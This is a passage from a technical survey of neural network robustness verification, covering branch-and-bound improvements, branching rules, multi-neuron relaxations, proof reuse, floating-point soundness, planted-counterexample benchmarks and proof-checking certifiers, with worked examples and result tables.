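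In the example of x₁ + 0.5x₂, the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 cuts the square along its diagonal, but both coordinates can still reach −1 and 1. Relaxed clipping therefore leaves the box unchanged and the bound at 1.5, while complete clipping lowers the bound to 0.5. Complete clipping finds the best β without gradient steps by checking, in order, the values where 1 − β or 0.5 − β is zero, because the bound can change direction only there. With several constraints, the program adjusts one multiplier at a time. In a test, this took 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi limited to ten iterations.

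When a network has few inputs, verifiers usually split the input box instead of the neurons. A bound that fails on the whole box may still prove the property on part of it, and clipping can then remove that part. In the two-neuron example, CROWN's lower bound on the margin is 0.5 − x₁, which is positive wherever x₁ < 0.5, so only the part with x₁ ≥ 0.5 remains. There, both weighted sums range from −0.5 to 2, the upper lines become h ≤ 0.8(z + 0.5), and h₁ + h₂ is at most 2.4. The margin is therefore at least 0.1, and the property holds without any split.

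On ACAS Xu, complete clipping reduced the number of cases from 7.2 million to 1.5 million. Relaxed clipping left 2.6 million but was slightly faster overall. It proved 139 properties in 150 seconds, whereas Reluplex had needed about 110 hours for 41 such proofs. On a control benchmark, complete clipping removed 96% of 142 million cases, but the time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds. On a third benchmark, complete clipping halved the number of cases but almost doubled the time.

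The table below shows the cumulative effect of cuts and clipping when the search splits on neurons. The first three networks come from Dathathri and colleagues, and "Adv" means adversarial training. The last two rows each use 200 competition problems on substantially larger networks. Each cell gives certified accuracy and mean time per proved image. The last column gives the upper limit set by attacks.

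| Network | β-CROWN | With CPLEX cuts | With BICCOS | BICCOS and clipping | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv, ε = 0.3 | 71.0%, 4.3 s | 71.5%, 6.6 s | 76.0%, 6.9 s | 76.0%, 6.4 s | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, ε = 2/255 | 45.5%, 5.3 s | 48.5%, 4.8 s | 48.5%, 3.9 s | 48.5%, 3.1 s | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv, ε = 2/255 | 47.0%, 8.3 s | 49.5%, 12.2 s | 51.0%, 10.8 s | 51.5%, 7.7 s | 65.0% |
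| CIFAR-100 | 59.5%, 8.2 s | – | 60.5%, 8.8 s | 65.5%, 8.2 s | 84.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5%, 8.7 s | – | 69.0%, 9.7 s | 72.0%, 10.5 s | 78.5% |

The semidefinite method of Dathathri and colleagues had certified 43.4%, 39.6% and 32.8% of images on the first three networks, and took more than 20 hours per image. Branch-and-bound now decides almost every image on the two smaller networks. On CNN-B-Adv, 13.5% of images remain undecided, and improvements since β-CROWN have reduced that share by only a quarter.

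### Choosing the neuron

A poor split near the top of the tree duplicates work in everything below it. BaBSR, a widely used rule from 2020, uses a quick formula to estimate how much splitting each neuron would raise the bound, then splits the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses BaBSR to shortlist neurons, computes bounds for both halves of each candidate split, and chooses the split that improves the bound most. With β-CROWN on the Base network, FSB reduced the mean number of cases from 509,609 to 208,018.

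In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulate two successive splits instead of one. This takes more computation, so they do it only near the top of the tree and return to a faster rule below. In Marabou, a split that stabilises p neurons in one half and q in the other scores pq/(p + q + 1), which favours splits that help both halves. Stabilising 9 neurons in one half and 1 in the other scores 0.8, while stabilising 5 in each scores 2.3.

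Lookahead's largest gain was 57%, from 30 to 47 solved problems out of 235, with Marabou on a CPU. That result came at a depth setting of 5; at 4, 6 or 8, lookahead solved only 36. On the other benchmarks, the change ranged from three fewer solved problems to 12 more. Lookahead can save time on hard problems but slow down easy ones. One hard problem took 66 seconds instead of 538, while an easy one took 2.5 seconds instead of 0.2. In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved two more problems than FSB across six benchmarks and was 15% to 24% faster on average.

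Li, Song and Li (2026) propose another branching rule in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*. When a proof fails, they run the real network at the input where the linear bound on the margin is lowest. If the real margin is also negative, that input is a counterexample. Otherwise, at least one neuron's line must differ from its real output there. They score each neuron by the gap between its upper line and its real output, multiplied by the size of its coefficient in the bound. They exclude gaps between the lower line and the ReLU because α-CROWN can already reduce them by changing the slopes.

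In the two-neuron example, the bound 0.5 − x₁ is lowest along the edge x₁ = 1. At the corner (1, −1), the upper line for h₁ gives 1, but the neuron's actual output is 0, while the line for h₂ is exact. The rule therefore splits on h₁, although both neurons have the same range. The next table compares this rule with the older ones inside α,β-CROWN. Each cell gives the mean number of cases and the mean time.

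| Rule | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 63,474, 40.7 s | 33,533, 25.2 s | 1,699, 9.8 s |
| Relaxation gap | 48,757, 29.4 s | 52,884, 30.9 s | 8, 7.1 s |
| FSB | 34,936, 26.1 s | 19,768, 19.6 s | 6, 10.3 s |

The relaxation-gap rule took no longer than BaBSR on 93% of the problems for the Wide network, but its mean time was longer because of a few difficult problems. FSB needed the fewest cases on all three networks and the least time on two of them.

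Lower bounds can only prove robustness. To find counterexamples, and to measure how far a lower bound is from the true minimum, a verifier needs upper bounds as well. Li, Kazi and colleagues compute them by writing each unstable ReLU exactly:

$$z = p - q, \qquad h = p, \qquad p \ge 0, \qquad q \ge 0, \qquad p\,q = 0 .$$

A general-purpose solver then searches for a low margin. It may stop at a local minimum, but every solution matches a real run of the network to within small numerical tolerances, so its margin is an upper bound on the true minimum. For 100 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.01, these bounds were on average within 0.0005 of the true minimum, compared with 0.17 for projected gradient descent.

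E-Globe also uses the solution to guide branching, by adding a bonus to FSB's score for splits that agree with the neurons' states at the low point. On the one problem where Li, Kazi and colleagues tested this, the lower bound rose faster than with FSB alone. They class E-Globe as incomplete because it may stop with a small gap between the bounds. Better upper bounds also help little when an image is robust, since the search must still prove every case.

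### Why the number of cases still explodes

As a simplified example, assume that the first bound on the margin is −1 and that each split raises it by 0.05 in both halves. The tree then needs 20 levels and has about a million final cases. At β-CROWN's rate on the Base network, roughly 1,800 cases per second, this takes ten minutes. If each split raises the bound by only 0.025, the tree needs 40 levels, and the same hardware takes about 20 years. Doubling the speed allows one more level in the same time, so the 4,000-fold gain over linear programming allows about twelve more.

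Large networks without certified training are hard to verify with branch and bound because they have many unstable neurons. The errors of these neurons add up to a very negative first bound, and each split removes the error of only one neuron and of any others that become stable with it. Cuts, clipping and better branching rules can reduce the number of cases a hundredfold on some problems because they increase the gain per split. But the number of levels of splitting still grows with the number of neurons that matter to the proof. Even with clipping, two stability proofs for a simulated quadrotor each required more than a billion cases and about a day of computing.

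Certified training avoids much of the branch-and-bound search by leaving fewer unstable neurons to split. Without it, the search often times out on large networks even when they seem robust, as it did on De Palma's adversarially trained networks.

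## Concentrating the effort on the neurons and inputs that decide (2021–2026)

Branch-and-bound slows down when a proof depends on many neurons, but often only a few matter. In the ACAS Xu experiments, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons fixed all the others. Similarly, a fast bound certifies some images at once, while others take hours. Several methods therefore run a fast analysis on everything and reserve slower reasoning for the neurons or images where the fast analysis fails.

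### Bounding several neurons together

The convex relaxation barrier limits how tight the bounds can be for any method that relaxes each activation separately. A *multi-neuron relaxation* can give bounds tighter than this limit because its inequalities involve the outputs of several neurons at once.

In the two-neuron example, CROWN bounds each output by the line h ≤ ½z + 1, where z is the neuron's input. Since the two inputs add up to 2x₁, the two lines together give h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2. A joint bound instead looks for the largest value of h₁ + h₂ − x₁ over the four on/off cases:

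| h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − x₁ | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ | 1 |
| on | off | x₂ | 1 |
| off | on | −x₂ | 1 |
| off | off | −x₁ | 1 |

Hence h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2, so the margin is at least 0.5, and this bound is exact. Each line exceeds its ReLU by 1 − |z|/2, and |z₁| + |z₂| is at most 2 in the square, so the two errors always add up to at least 1. The bound improves because the joint inequality removes this excess of 1.

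This derivation splits both neurons, as branch-and-bound does, but discards the split once it has the inequality. The verifier can then use the inequality in every later bound without enlarging the search tree. The difficulty is the number of groups and cases. A layer with 100 unstable neurons has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and a group of k neurons has up to 2ᵏ cases.

PRIMA, which β-CROWN outperformed in the tests described earlier, approximates these joint relaxations for many small groups of neurons. In 2022 Ferrari and three co-authors combined the relaxations with branch-and-bound in a verifier called MN-BaB, which uses multipliers to include the joint inequalities in each bound, as with cuts. The tighter bounds reduce the number of cases MN-BaB has to check, but each case takes longer.

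### Relaxing only a few neurons jointly

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, generate joint inequalities for only two or three neurons at a time. They adapted their selection rule from a branching rule, on the grounds that a neuron worth splitting is one whose relaxation is too loose:

1. Fix an unstable neuron on and then off. In each state, compute linear bounds on the network's output in terms of that neuron's input.
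2. Combine the bounds from the two states. The neuron's score is the average width of the range they leave for the output.
3. Choose the layer whose unstable neurons have the highest total score, and take the two or three highest-scoring neurons in it.
4. Bound their sums and differences jointly, by computing a bound in every on/off case and keeping the loosest.
5. Use linear programs to tighten the ranges of the other neurons with the new inequalities, and repeat up to ten times.

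The groups of neurons stay small because the number of sign combinations to bound rises from 4 for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four. In a worked example with four unstable neurons, eight inequalities on two of them raised the lower bound on the output from −0.15 to 0.1. Twelve inequalities covering all four neurons gave the same bound.

Shmuel and Katz added the method to Marabou, but only for the bounds computed before the first split, because repeating it after every split would take too long. The next table shows how many of 344 robustness queries on MNIST networks Marabou settled within about four hours each. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to 0.

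| Activations | Hidden neurons | Queries | DeepPoly only | Partial | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers | 500 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers | 800 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers | 392 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign, maximum | 511 | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, products, softmax | 586 | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU, sigmoid | 280 | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
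| Total | | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

One network accounts for 65 of the 99 additional queries. Plain Marabou was faster on dozens of easy queries because they did not require the tighter bounds. Relaxing nearly all neurons jointly usually took too long, but it worked best on the network with products and softmax. The experiments support choosing a few neurons, but they were run only within Marabou, on a two-core machine and with at most 800 neurons. Shmuel and Katz leave a comparison with PRIMA and β-CROWN to future work.

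### Exact constraints only where the relaxation fails

A failed relaxation also helps identify which neurons need exact treatment. The verifier in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) uses this information. It first searches for a violation in the linear relaxation. If there is none, the property holds. Otherwise, it runs the real network on the input it found, as counterexample-guided branching does. If the input is not a real counterexample, the verifier picks one or more neurons whose values in the relaxation differ from the real ReLU, imposes the exact on/off condition on them and searches again.

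A proof found in any round is valid even if most neurons are still relaxed, because the relaxed problem includes every real run of the network. Each round makes at least one more neuron exact, so the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of unstable neurons.

In the two-neuron example, the relaxation allows h₁ = h₂ = 1.5 at the input (1, 0), where both real outputs are 1. If the verifier makes h₁ exact, the relaxation still allows h₂ = 1 at (1, 1), where the real output of h₂ is 0. Once h₂ is exact as well, no violation remains. Here the method solves the full exact problem after two unsuccessful attempts. It saves time only if the verifier can stop long before making every neuron exact.

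Gokavarapu proves that the algorithm is sound but only outlines a protocol for testing it on the VNN-COMP benchmarks, so how often it can stop early is unknown.

### How much of a finished proof is needed

Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023), in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, examine which neurons a finished proof depends on. They call the verifier's guaranteed range for each neuron in the last hidden layer a *proof feature*, and delete a feature by setting that neuron's outgoing weights to zero. A set of features is *sufficient* if the verifier still proves the property with all other features deleted.

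Finding the smallest sufficient set among n neurons could require checking 2ⁿ sets. Banerjee and colleagues instead rank each neuron by the most it can contribute to the margin,

$$|w| \cdot \max(|l|, |u|),$$

where w is its weight in the margin and l and u are the ends of its range. They delete low-ranked neurons first, and the number of verifier runs grows only with the logarithm of n. They had reason to expect small sets, because a 2021 study of single predictions had found that fewer than ten features of this layer were enough to preserve the accuracy of leading networks.

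On MNIST and CIFAR-10, proofs for ordinarily trained networks relied on spurious patterns in the image. Certified training removed the reliance on those patterns, but also on some meaningful ones. Combining adversarial and certified training kept more of the meaningful patterns.

A verifier must still account for the neurons outside a small sufficient set, because deleting them changes the network. In the two-neuron example with the margin 4.5 − h₁ − h₂, intervals prove that the margin is at least 0.5. After deleting h₁, they prove that 4.5 − h₂ is at least 2.5, so h₂ alone is a sufficient set. But the original proof also needs an upper limit on h₁. If h₁ could reach 5, the original margin could be negative while the reduced network still passed.

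The ranking also comes too late to save much work, because it needs the ranges of the last hidden layer, and computing ranges layer by layer takes most of the time in methods such as CROWN. The experiments show which neurons dominate a margin, which is useful for interpreting a proof. Katz and colleagues' observation about splits is better evidence that a proof can be found by reasoning exactly about only a few neurons.

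### Cheap verifiers first

Tjeng and colleagues saved effort within a network by solving linear programs only for neurons whose interval ranges straddled zero. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, apply the same idea to whole images. They order several incomplete verifiers from fastest to slowest, run them in turn on each image, and stop as soon as one certifies the image.

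If every verifier in the cascade is sound, so is the cascade, and it certifies every image that at least one of them certifies. Its certified accuracy is therefore at least that of the best single verifier. With two verifiers, the mean time per image is

$$T_1 + (1-p)\,T_2 ,$$

where T₁ and T₂ are their mean times and p is the share of images that the faster one certifies. The cascade beats running the slower verifier alone only if p is greater than T₁/T₂. An image that is not robust passes through every stage, unless an attack finds a counterexample first.

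Maleki and colleagues combined Wong and Kolter's linear bound with a semidefinite verifier in a cascade. They tested it on two MNIST networks with 500 hidden neurons, one trained with a semidefinite bound and the other with the linear bound. The table gives certified accuracy at ε = 0.1 and mean time per image. The method in the last row also solves the semidefinite problem in steps, starting with fewer constraints and leaving out those that hardly tighten the bound.

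| Method | Trained with semidefinite bound | Trained with linear bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bound only | 42% | 82% |
| Semidefinite verifier only | 88%, 329 min | 88%, 329 min |
| Cascade | 88%, 191 min | 88%, 59 min |
| Cascade with simplified steps | 88%, 111 min | 88%, 35 min |

The largest saving is 89.5%, which the paper reports as "up to ∼90%". The size of the saving depends mostly on how well the linear bound suits the network. Every cascade time in the table equals the mean semidefinite time multiplied by the share of images that the linear bound left unresolved, 58% or 18%. The times therefore seem to be calculated rather than measured, on the assumption that the unresolved images take no longer than average, although they are the harder ones.

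Running the semidefinite verifier in steps, from looser to tighter versions, did not save time. The loosest version took 104 minutes per image and certified 42% of them, while the middle version took 152 minutes and certified 88%. Running the loosest version first, then the middle one on the images left uncertified, took 192 minutes per image on average, longer than running the middle version alone. This follows from the condition above, since 42% is less than 104/152, or 68%.

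The semidefinite verifier is also a very slow baseline. On a 500-neuron network with certified training, Tjeng and colleagues' exact solver took about five minutes per image, although it left a sixth of the images undecided.

A cascade can certify more images than any single verifier in it. In one test, the linear bound certified 14% of images, the semidefinite verifier 22%, and the cascade 36%, so the first two had no certified images in common. Maleki and colleagues say this happened because the semidefinite solver often failed to converge.

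### Sharing a proof between images

Cascades still verify each image from the beginning. *Shared certificates*, which Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2022, reuse parts of earlier proofs. First, a program verifies thousands of training images, records the region of values each one can produce at some hidden layer, and enlarges these regions into a few templates. An exact verifier then proves that every point in a template leads to the right class. For a new image, the program computes bounds only up to that layer. If the region fits inside a template, the proof is complete.

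Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) report in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that this method's highest speedup over ordinary DeepZ is 1.21 times. Preparing the templates takes several hours, so the method is worthwhile only for a large number of new images. It does not speed up verification for an image whose region fits no template.

Their own system, BaVerLy, needs no templates, because it verifies small groups of images from the test set together:

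1. Run each image through the network and record which neurons are on. Group images of the same class whose records differ in the fewest neurons.
2. Compute the ranges for each image separately up to a chosen hidden layer.
3. From that layer onwards, solve one mixed-integer program for the whole group. It has an additional 0/1 variable for each image, and exactly one of them must be 1, so the values entering the remaining layers must lie in the box of one of the images.
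4. If the program has no solution, every image in the group is robust. If it has one, the variable equal to 1 identifies a suspect image. Verify that image separately, and continue with the rest.

BaVerLy is complete because the separate check in step 4 is exact. It adjusts the group size as it runs, favouring sizes at which it has verified the most images per second.

The records matter because enclosing dissimilar images in one box creates unstable neurons. In the two-neuron example, both neurons are on throughout the box of radius 0.1 around (0.9, 0) and off throughout the box of the same radius around (−0.9, 0), so both problems are linear. In the smallest box containing both, x₁ ranges from −1 to 1 and both neurons are unstable, which makes the combined problem harder than either of the original two.

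When Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen merged the images at the input into one enclosing box, they proved at most two of 98 MNIST images robust in ten hours. BaVerLy determined whether each of the 98 was robust in 1.4 hours.

On sets of 100 images of the same class, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as the solver of Tjeng and colleagues, run on one image at a time. In the best case, the time fell from 23.6 to 5.75 hours, a speedup of 4.1. For the first 100 test images, which belong to different classes, the speedup was between 1.4 and 2.6. It was smallest for a network that was robust on only 69 of the 88 images it classified correctly, since each suspect image needs a separate check.

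The networks had between 500 and 7,144 neurons, and the radius for CIFAR-10 was only 0.001. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen did not compare BaVerLy with GPU-based branch-and-bound, which also processes many problems at once but does not merge them.

### Reusing conflicts between queries

Many applications run a series of related queries on the same network, for example to find the largest radius at which an image is robust. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, save the conflicts (ruled-out combinations of neuron states) from one query and reuse them in the next.

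This reuse is sound if the new query is a *refinement* of the old one, meaning that the network is the same, the new perturbation set lies inside the old one, and every output that counts as a violation in the new query also counts as one in the old. If a combination of states contains no counterexample in the larger set, it contains none in the smaller set. The rule does not cover reuse between two different images, because neither perturbation set contains the other.

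Elsaleh and colleagues tested three applications in Marabou:

| Application | Without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Largest robust radius, 1,000 MNIST images | 160 solved, mean 315.6 s | 185 solved, mean 233.5 s |
| Splitting the input region, 491 queries on spacecraft docking | 489 solved, mean 84.1 s | 491 solved, mean 43.9 s |
| Smallest set of pixels that fixes the answer, traffic signs | 848.5 pixels on average | 844.2 pixels on average |

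The speedup is 1.35 times for the radius search and 1.92 times for input splitting. In the radius search, after a proof at one radius, every later query uses a larger radius and so is not a refinement, which means the conflicts from a completed proof are never reused. Only conflicts from queries that ended with a counterexample or a timeout can be reused. With input splitting, every new region lies inside the old one, so all the conflicts carry over.

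Reuse also requires earlier queries to produce conflicts. Only 70 of the 1,000 traffic-sign images produced any that a later query could reuse, and the table's averages cover only those 70. Marabou solved another 189 docking queries without splitting the input region, so there was nothing to reuse, and the table leaves them out.

### When most neurons are unstable

Suppose a network has 1,000 unstable neurons and the first bound on the margin is 10 below the true minimum. If three of the neurons cause 9 of those 10 units, exact reasoning about these three nearly closes the gap. If each neuron instead contributes 0.01, exact reasoning about three raises the bound by only 0.03, and a better selection rule cannot help because there is no small group to select. Joint inequalities for all the neurons would help, but they take too long to compute, as they did in the tests by Shmuel and Katz.

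The methods that work across images have the same weakness. Wong and Kolter's bound certified no images on a conventionally trained network, so starting a cascade with it would only have added running time. Merging images increases the number of unstable neurons, and a search that times out on every query may yield few useful conflicts.

Even where they work, most of these methods reduce the time by a constant factor, and a fourfold speedup allows only two more levels in the search tree. BaVerLy's speedups help when verifying a whole test set in which most images can already be verified, since a day of computing can shrink to six hours. They help little with an image whose proof needs forty levels of splits.

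## Whether a reported proof can be trusted (2021–2026)

A program that implements a sound algorithm can still give wrong answers, because it may contain a bug or rounding may turn a slightly negative bound into a positive one. Even a flawless verifier can produce a proof that does not hold for the deployed network, because most verifiers reason about real numbers while deployed networks compute in floating point. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, counts α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou among the tools that assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations. DeepZ and DeepPoly are among the few exceptions.

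### When rounding changes the answer

A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary digits, so one operation can be wrong by about 6 parts in 100 million. This is usually harmless, but the error can dominate when a network subtracts large numbers that nearly cancel. To see this in the two-neuron example, add a constant B = 33,554,436 to the input of both neurons and remove it again in the margin:

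$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl((x_1 + x_2) + B\bigr), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl((x_1 - x_2) + B\bigr), \qquad m = (2B - h_1 - h_2) + 2.5 .$$

In real arithmetic both neurons are always on, so B cancels and the margin is 2.5 − 2x₁, which is never below 0.5. But 32-bit numbers just above B are 4 apart. At (1, 1), the first neuron's input is B + 2, halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule rounds it to B + 4. The second neuron's input is exactly B, so the computed margin is −1.5. A program that adds x₁ to B before adding x₂ gets B for both neurons, and a margin of 2.5. The network's answer at this input therefore depends on the order of addition, which differs between software libraries.

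Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found such failures in trained networks. They attacked MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues:

1. Take a test image that the verifier has proved robust, and darken it until the proof only just succeeds.
2. Use the verifier to find the point in the perturbation set where the margin is lowest.
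3. Add random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel until the real network gives a different answer.

An attack tested on 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five implementations of the same convolution, broke the proof in 82 of the 320 cases. A fast GPU algorithm with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of those 82.

The darkened images are artificial, since they are chosen to be at the limit of what the verifier can prove. However, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) also reports violations inside the certified radius of unaltered test images.

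Loose bounds offer some protection. CROWN certified 29 of Jia and Rinard's 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. To fool CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to build a network in which one neuron is always 0 in real arithmetic and the rival score is fixed at 0.0000001. Rounding errors push the neuron above that score and change the network's answer. An attacker who supplies the network can exploit such errors. As Murray recounts, Zombori and colleagues built networks with a hidden trigger that a complete verifier declared robust, and Szász and colleagues built networks triggered by features of the computing environment, such as the order of summation.

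Verifying at a slightly larger ε does not solve the problem, because nothing limits the rounding error to the extra distance. A guarantee needs an explicit bound on the error, and that bound grows with the network. Murray computes it layer by layer. If D is the largest possible rounding error in the previous layer's outputs, the error after the next layer is at most

$$D' = \alpha D + \beta .$$

For a ReLU layer, α is slightly larger than the layer's Lipschitz constant, so each layer can magnify the errors of all earlier ones. The new error β grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms in each weighted sum and also increases with the size of the values the layer receives. In five-hidden-layer networks trained on particle-physics data, allowing for rounding reduced the share of certified inputs by 0.42 percentage points with 128 neurons per layer and by 5.93 points with 1,024.

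### Planted counterexamples

Programming errors are harder to bound. When a verifier reports a proof that no other tool can reproduce or refute, nobody knows whether the verifier is more capable than the others or has a bug. In VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, and no entrant found a counterexample to any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

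Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore built *SoundnessBench*, a set of test problems whose answers they knew in advance. For a random input with 10 to 75 coordinates, they chose a point near a corner of the perturbation set and assigned it a wrong class. They then trained a network on a loss with two parts. The first raised the wrong class's score at that point until it won by 0.01, because a larger margin would have made the point easier to find. The second was adversarial training, which removed counterexamples elsewhere. It reused the attacks from the last 300 passes through the data because training on only the newest ones struggled to converge.

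Finally, they run much stronger attacks, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and discard every planted point that the attacks find. In two networks they examined, the surviving points lay on average less than 0.001 from correctly classified inputs. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. It also contains ordinary instances, so developers cannot assume that every property is false. For the 2025 competition, the designers used only instances with a counterexample, and Kaulen and colleagues note that any reported proof there likely indicates a bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) used the benchmark again, with a residual network added.

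The tests exposed false proofs in three verifiers:

| Verifier | Network | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Average pooling, two networks | 10 of 10 splitting neurons, 7 of 10 splitting inputs |
| NeuralSAT | Average pooling, the same two | 10 of 10 splitting neurons, 4 of 10 splitting inputs |
| Marabou (2023 version) | Tanh | 10 of 10 |
| Marabou (2023 version) | Two vision transformers | 19 of 20 |

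α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share a library for computing bounds, which assumed that neighbouring pooling windows never overlap. In these networks they did, and the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have fixed the error. The cause of Marabou's false proofs is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi. Because the two verifiers with the shared library made the same mistake, agreement between tools is weaker evidence than it seems.

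No verifier reported a false proof on the plain convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks. However, a verifier that passes the benchmark could still be unsound, since a bug may appear only with layer types or sizes that the benchmark lacks.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can output a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. A counterexample needs no proof, because anyone can run the network on it. For a robust input, the verifier Marabou can produce a tree of cases that mirrors its search. Each final case comes with multipliers showing that its linear constraints contradict each other. Farkas' lemma, a theorem of linear programming, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution.

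In the original two-neuron example, a violation requires h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.5. When both neurons are on, the constraints include

$$h_1 - x_1 - x_2 = 0, \qquad h_2 - x_1 + x_2 = 0 .$$

With multipliers 1 and 1, they add up to h₁ + h₂ − 2x₁ = 0. But the left-hand side is at least 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so no violation exists in this case. When h₁ is off, the contradiction needs the bound h₂ ≤ 2. This bound follows from the ReLU because x₁ − x₂ cannot exceed 2, and the proof includes it as a *lemma* with its own multipliers.

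The checker confirms that the splits cover every case, that each lemma follows from earlier bounds, and that each final case contains a contradiction. It only multiplies, adds and compares, without searching or solving a linear program.

The proofs are long because the verifier stores every lemma it derives. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) shortens them by tracing each contradiction back to the lemmas it uses and deleting the rest. It also removes lemmas that a contradiction uses but does not need. For example, when h₁ is off, the lemma h₂ ≤ 2 contradicts the requirement that h₂ be at least 2.5. If the verifier already knew that h₂ ≤ 2.3, it would not need the lemma, because 2.3 is also below 2.5.

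The next table gives averages before and after minimisation. Proof size is the number of multiplier lists, each with one entry per linear equation in the problem.

| Benchmark | Neurons per network | Proof size | Verification time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 → 52,890 | 266 → 295 s | 66 → 7.8 s |
| Control certificates | 65–198 | 163,592 → 51,284 | 87 → 93 s | 14 → 2.6 s |
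| Sentence classifiers | 128 | 55,067 → 10,119 | 14.7 → 14.9 s | 5.9 → 1.0 s |
| MNIST | 1,750 | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,278 → 1,583 s | 1,633 → 266 s |

Memory was the tighter limit on ACAS Xu. Without minimisation, Marabou proved 82 of 180 queries and ran out of its 16 GB of memory on 57. Tracing dependencies alone eliminated the memory failures and raised the number proved to 107, but 29 queries then reached the five-hour time limit.

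These experiments used Marabou's own checker. Desmartin and colleagues have written a checker with verified code, and Isac and colleagues plan to extend that checker to lemmas. The proofs also don't account for rounding in the deployed network, because they model a network that computes with real numbers.

Another way to shorten a proof is to verify a smaller network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) combines a proof that the property holds for a simplified network with a proof that the simplified network's outputs include all those of the original. The simplification removes neurons with similar ranges and replaces their contribution to the next layer with an interval. If the two-neuron example had the margin 4.5 − h₁ − h₂, the method could remove both neurons, because intervals are enough to prove that property.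 With the original constant of 2.5, intervals are not enough, so the method must restore neurons and try again.

Elboher and colleagues' procedure can use any fast verifier until a simplified network passes, and only then generates the proof. They expect smaller proofs but leave the measurements to later work. The two-neuron example suggests the method will work less well when the property depends on how neurons vary together, because the simplified network may then have to be almost as large as the original.

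### A certifier with verified code

If a certifier is simple enough, its code can be verified once, and its individual answers need no proofs. Lipschitz certificates suit this approach because the final check only compares the margin with the Lipschitz constant times ε. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes such a certifier, written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

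Tobler and colleagues also found serious bugs in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues. That certifier estimated each layer's Lipschitz constant by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. It also added a small number to avoid division by zero, which made the estimate far too low for layers with small weights. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which hardly changes the network's true constant. The certifier then reported 98.42% certified accuracy on MNIST at an L2 radius of 1.58, but attacks succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

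The verified program uses Gram iteration, which approaches the constant from above. It replaces the weight matrix M with MᵀM, repeats this n times, and takes the 2ⁿ-th root of the result's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). For the first layer of the two-neuron example, the successive bounds are 2, 1.68, 1.54 and 1.48, while the true constant is √2, or about 1.41. Stopping early therefore loosens the certificate without making it false.

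On Fashion-MNIST, a network with 12 hidden layers and 1,664 hidden neurons reached a certified accuracy of 79.54% at an L2 radius of 0.25. The unverified certifier's figure was only 0.03 points higher. Computing the constants took 20 minutes, and each answer then took about 8 milliseconds. For a CIFAR-10 network with 1,536 hidden neurons, computing the constants took 19 hours because the program uses exact fractions.

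The Dafny proof still assumes that the network runs in real arithmetic. Murray tested whether the certificates' looseness makes up for this. In practice it did for networks with ordinary rounding, where a search found no false certificates for test images at the usual radii. He then added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect from the output. This lowered the network's accuracy by only 0.07 points, but he found 24 false certificates. The same manipulation produced 370 false certificates on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the certificates issued.

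Murray's new certifier subtracts two error terms from the computed margin, one for rounding at the given input and one for the worst rounding anywhere in the perturbation set. A certificate requires

$$\hat m(x) - L\varepsilon - E_{\text{centre}} - E_{\text{ball}} > 0 .$$

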